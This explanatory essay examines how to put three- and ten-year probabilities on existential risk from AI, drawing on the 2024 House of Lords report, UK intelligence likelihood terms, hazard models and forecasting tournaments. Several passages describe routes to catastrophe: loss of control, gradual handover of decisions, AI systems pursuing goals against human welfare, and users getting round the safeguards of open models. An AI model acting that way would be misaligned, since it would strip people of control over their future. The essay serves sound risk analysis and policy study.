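# The likelihood of existential risk from AI within three and ten years, and the government's duty to monitor it

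## What does it mean to give existential risk a three-year or ten-year probability?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Academics, forecasters and governments have tried to estimate this risk, usually as the probability that such a disaster happens within a set number of years, called the horizon. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee considered two horizons in *Large language models and generative AI*, a report of 2 February 2024 on the technology behind chatbots. It thought it almost certain that no such disaster would happen within three years and highly likely that none would within ten, but said that the government still has a duty to monitor the risk.

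A judgement about how likely an AI catastrophe is within three or ten years depends on which disaster it covers, when the period begins and ends, and what "highly likely" means in numbers. Two people who agree about the world can give very different figures for "AI risk" because they have settled these points differently.

### Which disaster

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) sets this beside Nick Bostrom's wider definition, which covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. On either definition, extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes it from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but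 lose any realistic way to steer their future. Disempowerment is the most open to dispute. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) counts the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, but allows that someone optimistic about what AI systems would do with the future could think the loss much smaller.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover. The number of people who must be harmed differs between sources by a factor of several hundred thousand. The Lords committee used the scale in the government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds in damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example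 and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold at harm to about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, and treats existential risk as a separate category.

Probabilities differ greatly between catastrophe and extinction, even when the same group estimates both. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on a 2022 tournament in which AI experts gave a median probability of 12% that by 2100 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity, and 3% that it would reduce the population below 5,000, the tournament's threshold for extinction. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-run forecasts, gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Neither question covered the permanent disempowerment of a living population, which would count as existential under Ord's definition.

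Sienicki and Sienicki write the relation between the two kinds of risk as a sum:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without catastrophe)

Here Q is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent endpoint after a catastrophe. With an illustrative 10% chance of catastrophe and a Q of 0.9, the first term is 1%. People live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, which is a reason to think Q is high when the endpoint is extinction. The second term covers outcomes that happen without an acute disaster first, so a forecaster who leaves it out is assuming it is zero.

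### Three routes, and a possible accelerant

Most accounts of how AI could do such damage follow one of three routes. The first is deliberate misuse, in which a person, group or state uses a working system to cause enormous harm. The Lords committee's example is a model that lowers the barriers to making and releasing a biological or chemical agent. The second is a sudden loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them in time. The third is a gradual handover, in which institutions pass more and more decisions to AI systems because each transfer looks sensible on its own, until they have no practical way to take the decisions back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) divides its chapters similarly, into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks (including risks to human autonomy).

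The routes can overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that loss of control could begin with people deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system, or could happen slowly as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Loss of control also varies in degree. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition from Bengio and colleagues, in which systems are outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Only cases where regaining control is impossible could qualify as existential risks.

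A short horizon suits a pandemic or a sudden loss of control, which can be dated, better than it suits a gradual handover. A gradual handover may pass the point of no return years before anyone notices, and, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. To give that route a three-year probability, a forecaster has to decide what would count as its happening in a given year. The natural choice is the year in which the last realistic chance of reversal disappears, though observers at the time might not be able to tell.

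Recursive self-improvement raises the opposite difficulty, since it could bring about much change in a short time. The term means AI systems building more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term for both a system that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI developer Anthropic sets the threshold at an AI that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and states that the field has not reached it.

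Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to the first that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. He uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this period would last eighteen months at full speed. A period that short could fall entirely inside or entirely outside a three-year horizon.

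### Putting words to numbers

British intelligence analysts use a fixed vocabulary for likelihood, the probability yardstick. Defence Intelligence developed the first version in the early 2000s, according to the UK government, and analysts across the intelligence community now use an updated form. The Cabinet Office, in its *Risk assessment methodology*, applies it to malicious risks such as terrorist attacks in the National Risk Register. The current ranges stand in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025):

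| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

If the Lords committee used its phrases in this sense, it put the chance of an existential disaster at no more than about 5% within three years and roughly 10% to 20% within ten. The second range may surprise a reader who found "highly likely not" reassuring.

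The yardstick is coarse at low probabilities, where estimates of existential risk need precision. "Remote chance" covers everything from one in twenty down to the one in a million that the tournament's superforecasters gave for extinction by 2030, a 50,000-fold range. The difference hardly matters for most intelligence questions, but when the event is the end of humanity, the term is too broad to show how likely it is.

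Analysts also rate their confidence, separately from likelihood. The UK government's guidance has them rate it as high, moderate or low, based on the information behind the assessment, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. The rating indicates how easily the judgement might change. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, but might call an AI disaster a remote chance with low confidence, meaning that modest new evidence could move the estimate a long way. The UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards* (PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment) ask analysts to give both likelihood and confidence and, where appropriate, to identify indicators that would alter their uncertainty.

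### From ten years to three

A ten-year probability gives the total risk over the decade, but not how that risk is spread across the years. The hazard rate describes that spread. It is the chance that an event happens in a given year (or month) if it has not happened before. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability that the event has happened by the end of the period is 1 − e^(−H). Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. After a year, H is 0.12 and the probability is about 11%. If the hazard stays the same, the probability is 30% after three years and 70% after ten. The example is relevant because the AI Futures Project has suggested 1% a month as a possible cap on the existential risk that each leading AI company may create.

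A 10% risk over ten years corresponds to a cumulative hazard, H, of about 0.105. If the hazard is constant, the risk is about 1.05% a year and 3.1% over the first three years. If the hazard instead doubles every year, the tenth year's hazard is 512 times the first year's, and the ten years add up to 1,023 times the first year's. The first three years add up to only 7 times the first year's hazard, or 7/1,023 of H, so the risk over those years is about 0.07%.

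Other paths fall in between. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the extinction hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it climbs by equal steps when an AI-driven economy grows exponentially. The middle row below uses a simple path of this kind, with hazards in the ratio 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10.

| Path of the hazard | First year | First three years | Tenth year, if reached safely | Years four to ten, after three quiet years |
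|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.05% | 3.1% | 1.05% | 7.1% |
| Rising by equal steps | 0.19% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Doubling every year | 0.01% | 0.07% | 5.1% | 9.9% |

All three paths give a 10% risk over the decade. The last column shows that on the doubling path, almost all of that risk remains after three years without disaster. Three quiet years are also weak evidence of which path the world is on, because they were very likely on every path. Someone who began with even odds between the constant path and the doubling path would afterwards favour the doubling path by about 50.8 to 49.2. Better evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as what AI systems can do and how well people control them.

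### Why the horizons do not convert

Dividing a long-run probability by the number of years assumes a constant hazard. This is reasonable for some risks, such as asteroid strikes, which are about as likely in one decade as in the next. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroids as an example of what Bostrom calls a state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. A step risk comes with a particular transition, such as the creation of the first AI far beyond human ability, and does not build up over time.

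Gan's model of AI includes both kinds of risk. Each month that a powerful model operates adds state risk, and each advance to a stronger model adds step risk, regardless of its speed. Where step risk dominates, the probability of catastrophe over a given period is roughly the chance that the transition happens in that period multiplied by the chance that it goes fatally wrong. Suppose the transition has a 5% chance of happening within three years and a 50% chance within ten, and that if it happens, it has a 20% chance of going fatally wrong. The risk is then 1% over three years and 10% over ten. Dividing the ten-year risk evenly across the years would give 3% over three years, which is three times too high.

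The tournament's medians provide a rough check on this. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%. If that risk were spread evenly from late 2022, it would be about 0.3% by 2030, but their median for 2030 was 0.02%, around fifteen times lower. For superforecasters, the gap was a factor of several hundred. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because medians for separate questions need not describe any one person's view, but both groups clearly expected most of the danger to come after 2030.

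Deriving an annual rate from a long-run forecast requires further assumptions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives one for engineered pandemics by assuming a date when the dangerous period begins and a constant rate from then on. A different starting date would give a different annual risk from the same forecast.

The wording of a forecast also affects the period it covers. "By 2030" has a fixed end, so it covers about eight years for a forecaster in October 2022 but about four for one in October 2026. The end of "within a decade" depends on when the statement is made. The Lords committee's three years end in February 2027 and its ten in February 2034, so anyone who repeats its words later is making a different claim. On the doubling path, a person who correctly gave 10% for the next decade would have to give about 57% for the decade starting three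 years later, if no disaster had happened and the doubling continued. A real hazard need not behave like that, but the example shows that ten-year figures from different dates can differ greatly even if nobody has changed their mind.

Forecasts to 2100 cover decades that a ten-year forecast does not, and long-run forecasts also have different end dates. Ord's figure for existential catastrophe runs to about 2120 and uses his broad definition, which is why Hadshar warns against comparing it directly with the tournament's figures for extinction by 2100. Other estimates are conditional. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AI able to substitute fully for human labour had arrived by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Turning the 1% into a three-year or ten-year forecast would require the chance that such AI arrives in that period and the chance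 that extinction then follows before the period ends.

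## What did the House of Lords committee conclude in 2024, and from what evidence?

The House of Lords committee began its inquiry in July 2023. According to the inquiry's official page, UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the committee asked what needed to happen over the next one to three years for the UK to respond to the opportunities and risks of large language models. These systems learn patterns in huge quantities of text and use them to predict what comes next. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative peer who chaired the committee, told witnesses that it would look three years ahead and concentrate on "the here and now", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The committee therefore did not plan to look ten years ahead or to assess existential risk from AI in general.

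The committee heard 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence and took technical advice from Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. Most of the evidence concerned matters other than existential risk, such as copyright, competition between AI companies and the readiness of regulators. Existential risk takes up seven of the report's 259 numbered paragraphs.

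Those paragraphs are part of a wider argument about government strategy. In March 2023 ministers had presented AI mainly as an opportunity, and in April they gave a new taskforce the job of building British AI capability and encouraging adoption. By November they had hosted an international summit on AI safety and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, had a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade. A UK Parliament transcript records a hearing at which Stowell raised the shift with Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI. He accepted that the government's tone had veered between innovation and risk, and said he hoped to give the two equal emphasis in future.

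The committee concluded that the government had moved too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". Stowell warned against missing opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", in a statement included in *large language models and generative ai house of lords report*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The committee's view of existential risk supported its case for rebalancing policy, which may help to explain why it stated that view more strongly in some places than in others.

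### Catastrophe within three years

The House of Lords committee expected language models to make existing crimes easier before they created new kinds of danger. It listed cyber attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation as the most immediate security risks, with impacts from "minor" to "moderate" on the National Risk Register's scale, where "moderate" means at most 200 deaths.

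The committee then described three ways a model might cause a catastrophe, the top level on that scale. The first was the release of a biological or chemical agent. The committee cited evidence that language models could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm. An attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities. The second was a destructive cyber tool that could act semi-autonomously and improve itself. Recent research suggested that no such tool existed, but developers were already making progress on its components. The third was a sudden failure in a model connected to water, gas or electricity systems. Engineers might find such a failure very hard to repair because they could not trace how the model worked.

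The committee judged catastrophes of this size "not likely" within three years, but would not rule them out. It based this on oral evidence and on written submissions from the Royal Academy of Engineering, the government's technology department, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The last three were developing the models in question, and the committee had itself warned that organisations may have an interest in playing the risk up or down. The companies may still be right, but their possible conflict of interest is a reason to want an independent check on the judgement.

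Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the warning signs for pandemics were well understood, but that nobody had spelled out equivalent signs for the more catastrophic AI risks. She saw spelling them out as part of the AI Safety Institute's work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that industries such as nuclear power must show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that developers of language models could not do so. The committee's judgement of "not likely" therefore summarised expert opinion and was not based on a measured failure rate.

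John McDermid, who studies safety-critical systems at the University of York, said that civil aviation designs its software so that engineers can find faults quickly. When a computer failure disrupted British air traffic control in 2014, engineers found the bug within 45 minutes. McDermid did not think this kind of analysis was yet possible for language models.

The committee called the lack of warning indicators an "intelligence blind spot". It thought catastrophe unlikely in the short term, but asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe, with warning indicators, as an immediate priority. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, with powers to suspend a release or order a recall. It thought companies' voluntary promises would not be enough in the long term.

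The committee had another reason to worry about openly available models. Google DeepMind told it that once a developer releases a model openly, users can get round its safeguards and nobody can reverse the spread of its capabilities. An open release in the second year of a forecast would therefore add risk in every later year. The committee thought a ban on open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective, and asked the institute to find ways of tracking them instead.

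### The evidence for the ten-year judgement

In the committee's baseline scenario for existential risk, organisations first build extremely capable AI into important systems for political, economic or military advantage. Humans then lose control, either because they gradually hand decisions to systems they do not understand or because the systems pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. This resembles the gradual handover, the route that is hardest to assign to a particular year. To illustrate the possible scale, however, the committee used estimates of 2 to 5 billion deaths from a nuclear war between superpowers and more than 7 billion from a biological extinction event. Its executive summary described existential risk as "a global threat to human life". The committee never settled whether a future in which people survive but permanently lose control would count, so it is unclear exactly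 which event its probabilities refer to.

Russell gave the fullest evidence on timing. He said that large language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but were "a piece of the puzzle". They lacked, among other things, the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which he thought an AI would probably need if it were to overcome human resistance. This supports the three-year judgement if researchers were unlikely to supply the missing abilities, and systems with those abilities were unlikely to cause a disaster, in that time. (How the forecast has fared since is a separate matter.)

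Russell's evidence gives much less support to the ten-year judgement. He "could not say with any certainty that it will take more than 20 years" to overcome these shortcomings, but someone could say that whether they put the chance of success within ten years at 5% or 50%. The committee reported his uncertainty accurately, but could not get a ten-year probability from it.

Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at Cohere, a company that builds language models, told the same hearing that he did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". The quoted remark has no time limit, and it is narrower than the committee's conclusion about existential risks, which is not restricted to language models. It leaves open what other kinds of AI, or systems that use language models as one component, might do by 2034.

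Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute emphasised that current capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require. The deadline for written evidence was 5 September 2023, so they were describing the systems of that summer. The committee also quoted Owen Larter, a public policy director at Microsoft, who expected AI safety to mature further in the coming years. That would lower the risk if safety kept pace with capabilities, but the committee offered no evidence about which would advance faster.

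The only numerical forecast came from surveys. The committee said that some surveys of people in the industry gave a 10% chance of human-level intelligence by 2035, while respondents to others thought it unlikely and were not concerned. It did not name the surveys, but cited a government discussion paper as its source.

The 10% figure would support the committee's conclusion if it were reliable and if an existential disaster required human-level AI. The risk before 2035 could then not exceed 10%, even if such an AI, once it arrived, were certain to cause a disaster by that date. But the figure does not cover disasters that less capable AI could cause. The committee had described how a language model might help someone release a dangerous pathogen, which would not require human-level AI.

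The committee cited no estimate of the probability of existential disaster itself. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimates for extinction by 2030 were far below 1% among both AI experts and superforecasters. Those figures would have supported the committee's conclusion better than most of the evidence it used, though they covered only extinction and stopped four years before the end of the committee's ten-year period.

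The committee's account of technical progress is another reason for caution about the ten-year horizon. It reported that the computing power used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million over the previous decade. Ian Hogarth, who led the government's AI taskforce, expected the next decade to bring up to a million times more, and with it "breath-taking capabilities". The committee also thought that unexpected leaps in what AI could do were a realistic possibility and hard to forecast, and that developers might use AI to automate some of the work of building AI. What AI systems could not do in 2023 is useful evidence about 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2034 if Hogarth was even roughly right.

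In its October 2023 paper *Future risks of frontier AI*, the Government Office for Science had been more reserved, finding too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable AI systems. In a speech on the government's findings that month, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI in extreme cases but told people not to lose sleep over it. The committee cited the paper on the difficulty of forecasting sudden leaps in capability, but left the paper's finding about an existential threat out of the section on existential risk.

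The paper's finding is compatible with the committee's judgement, since an event that nobody can rule out may still be very improbable, and the committee also accepted that the likelihood was above zero. But the committee went further than the Government Office for Science by turning a lack of evidence for a high risk into a statement about probability over ten years. The witnesses gave it reasonable grounds to think a disaster improbable within three years, but for ten years it had little evidence beyond the scepticism of some experts and a survey figure about a different event. "Highly likely not" may still have been a sensible opinion, but a reader could not have worked out from the evidence in those seven paragraphs whether the risk was nearer 1% or 15%.

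### What the words meant

The committee stated its view of existential risk three times, with different force each time. In paragraph 154 it wrote that the evidence indicated a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)", that disaster was almost certain not to occur within three years, and that it "seems highly likely" not to occur within the next decade. It acknowledged that the possibility and its timing remained a matter of debate and concern for some experts. The committee dropped the word "seems" from the ten-year claim in paragraph 155, its formal conclusion. It also hoped there that concerns would decline as understanding grew, and said the government still had a duty to monitor all eventualities.

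In its executive summary, the committee called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and did not mention the duty to monitor. A reader who saw only the summary would find a firmer dismissal than the committee had argued for. Showing that a concern is exaggerated requires knowing roughly how large the risk is and how large the worried people think it is. The committee had found no consensus on the long-term likelihood, and it did not set out the worried experts' probabilities. Several witnesses had complained that existential risk was distracting from more immediate problems, but that complaint is about priorities and could be justified even if the worried experts had the probability right.

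Paragraph 154 also uses two probability phrases that may conflict. On the probability yardstick, "highly likely not", which the paragraph applies to the next ten years, leaves a chance of roughly 10% to 20%, while "remote chance" means about 5% or less. The paragraph gives no period for the remote chance. If the remote chance covers the whole future, the two estimates cannot both be right, because the risk over all time cannot be smaller than the risk over the next ten years.

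The committee's wording can be read in at least three ways. The committee may have meant "remote chance" to cover only the next three years, in which case the phrase matches "almost certain" exactly and the committee's estimate of the ten-year risk is 10% to 20%. It may have used "highly likely" in the everyday sense of "very probably" and thought the chance of disaster was well below 10%. Or it may have chosen a weaker phrase for the longer period because it was less sure of its judgement, which would confuse its confidence with the likelihood of the event.

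The report does not settle the matter, because the committee never said it was using the yardstick. It used the word "yardstick" in paragraph 111, but for the National Risk Register's table of impacts. That table contains no probabilities, and the committee said it did not cover existential risk.

Some of the committee's wording does suggest the intelligence scale, which includes the set phrases "remote chance" and "realistic possibility". The committee used "realistic possibility" for both unexpected leaps in capability and connecting AI to machines that can move. If it meant the phrase in the technical sense, it put the chance of a game-changing leap at 40% to just under 50%. But it also wrote "not likely", "less likely" and "plausible", which are not on the scale. Its judgement that catastrophe was "not likely" within three years could mean any probability below 50%.

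The second reading, in which "highly likely" has its everyday sense, fits the rest of the report best. A committee that believed there was a 10% to 20% chance of existential disaster by 2034 would hardly have called concern about it exaggerated, or given it seven paragraphs without a recommendation of its own. This is an inference from the committee's tone, and it does not provide a number. The text supports the conclusion that the committee thought existential disaster improbable over both periods and was more certain about the shorter one. Quoting the committee as having estimated a 10% to 20% risk, or a risk below 5%, adds precision that it did not claim.

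The committee also did not rate its confidence separately. It had called the threat model "highly disputed", so it could have said that it had low confidence in its ten-year judgement.

### The government's reply and the Lords debate

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sent the committee a formal response. UK Parliament also lists a letter of 2 May 2024 from Stowell to Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, and Donelan's reply two weeks later. Stowell wrote to the department's most senior official on 29 October. By then the Conservatives, whose government the committee had criticised, had lost a general election, and it was up to a new government to act on the report's advice.

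The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, almost ten months after its publication. Hansard, the official record, published the debate as *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Stowell opened the debate. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, congratulated the committee on a thorough report and said the technology could bring considerable benefits. But he thought an existential risk deserved attention even at a low probability, because humanity would have no second chance.

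Someone could accept both of the committee's probabilities and still share his objection to treating existential risk mainly as a possible distraction. The engineers who found the air traffic control bug in 2014 could fix it and carry on. Nobody could do that after an existential disaster, so any precautions would have to be in place beforehand, while the disaster still looked improbable.

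## What do expert surveys and forecasting tournaments say about the near term?

The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament asked about 2030, which is less than ten years away. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed thousands of AI researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned a standing panel of experts since 2025. None of the three projects estimated the probability of existential disaster over the ten years that the House of Lords committee considered. Their questions cover 2030 and 2050 but no date between them, cover a whole century, or have no end date.

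### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed about the threats to humanity could persuade one another, and whether people who forecast the next few years more accurately tended to hold a particular view of the long run.

The tournament had 169 participants, but accounts differ on how many were in each group. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in her introduction, yet her results table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk. The introduction must have the two numbers the wrong way round, so there were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts came from several fields, and every "expert" median on AI in the tournament comes from only about 30 of them, who forecast AI risk as AI specialists.

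Participants went through four stages over about four months. They made their own forecasts, then refined these and their written reasons in teams. The 172 questions ranged from technical benchmarks that would resolve by 2024 to the survival of humanity in 2030, 2050 and 2100. One participant, replying to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, remembered a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, and waits of more than a week for feedback.

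The organisers could reward accuracy on a question about 2024 once the answer was known. For years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued reasons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the money rewarded things other than predicting extinction, because nobody could collect a prize after extinction.

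This problem is worst for extinction by 2030, which reciprocal scoring did not cover. If payment depends on the outcome, a participant loses no money by answering zero, because nobody would be paid if extinction happened. Professional pride may have kept participants honest, but they had no financial reason to raise a very low estimate.

The medians were as follows. The nuclear rows show how the superforecasters ranked AI against a more familiar danger.

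| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI reduces humanity below 5,000 people | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
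| Nuclear weapons reduce humanity below 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

In relative terms, the two groups disagreed most about the near term. The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. In percentage points, the gap was very small for 2030 and grew with each later date.

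The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were fifty times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and ten times as likely to cause extinction. But they thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2050.

The teams' discussions of AI focused mainly on whether sufficiently advanced systems would exist in time and whether they would have a plausible way to kill so many people. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, that hunting them down would take an AI a lot of effort for no benefit, and that humans would defend themselves. Others listed biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once. Timing matters most in an eight-year forecast, because a forecaster who expects no such system before 2040 can give a tiny probability for 2030 without deciding whether one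 could kill that many people.

Both groups treated AI as important despite the low probabilities they gave. The organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a hypothetical $50 billion between the major threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share on every question, except that in the closing survey the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion. Hadshar suggests they may have thought AI risk was underfunded relative to its size.

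### Who took part, and how the organisers asked

The way the two groups were recruited probably widened the gap between their forecasts. According to a passage of the full report quoted in the replies to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about existential risk. Another reader gave the dropout rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suspected that experts willing to spend months arguing about existential risk were unusually open to the idea. If so, the expert medians are higher than a random sample of AI specialists would have given. The replies give less reason to think that the participants were unrepresentative of superforecasters in general, though some of them may have known little about AI.

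The form of the question may matter even more. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts, because most had settled views, and on superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. That guess is reasonable, but even a much weaker effect would matter for numbers this small. A factor of 100 would turn the experts' 0.02% into 0.0002%.

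Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, gave a median of 0.0003% for extinction by 2030, close to the superforecasters' figure. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small social circle whose members have talked with each other for years. Their high scores are therefore weak evidence that they are right about AI.

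*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite payment for persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project with 22 people chosen for their disagreement. One side put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%.

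### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By the second half of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how accurate the participants were on those questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI went on to achieve on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

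| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each of the four results favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of two to four. Multiplying these factors gives about 65. That overstates the evidence, because all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models and so are closer to one independent result than to four.

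Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, though they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts in each field expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

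Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which is a reason to prefer group medians to any one person's forecast.

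The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results don't support giving superforecasters' low estimates more weight because of their record, or believing people about extinction because they foresaw AI progress. One reader of the tournament's announcement noticed that some of the strongest performers in another forecasting contest had higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that this was only a handful of cases and that community ties could explain it.

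A rough calculation suggests that correcting for the underestimate of AI progress would still leave both superforecasters and experts with low estimates of extinction risk by 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas, exists. The experts gave 9%. If extinction by AI requires AGI first, dividing each group's median extinction estimate by its AGI estimate implies a chance of extinction by 2030, given AGI by then, of about 0.01% for superforecasters and 0.2% for experts. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly. For their 2030 estimates to stop being low, both groups would also have to change their minds about how quickly AGI could become lethal.

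### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which drew answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, nearly a hundred times as many AI specialists as the tournament had. About 15% of those invited replied. The large sample reduces random error but does much less to reduce bias from self-selection, and nobody knows whether those who didn't reply would have given higher or lower figures.

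The survey has another advantage over the tournament. Its questions covered human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", not just deaths.

The time period is much less helpful. One version of the question covered the next 100 years, and the others had no end date. The survey did use ten-year and twenty-year horizons, but for questions about technical milestones.

For the 100-year version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large probabilities, which raise an average but barely affect the median. Neither figure alone represents the field's opinion, since the median describes a typical respondent and the mean also reflects how worried the most worried respondents are. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, the median would imply about 0.5% per decade and the mean about 1.5%, but if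 the risk rises over time, the figures for the first decade would be lower.

Small changes in wording had large effects on the forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an aggregate forecast of a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The date was 2116 when the question asked about every occupation becoming fully automatable, although a machine that can do every task better than a person ought to be able to do every job. Respondents also gave later dates when asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year than when asked for the year in which it would reach a given probability. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more.

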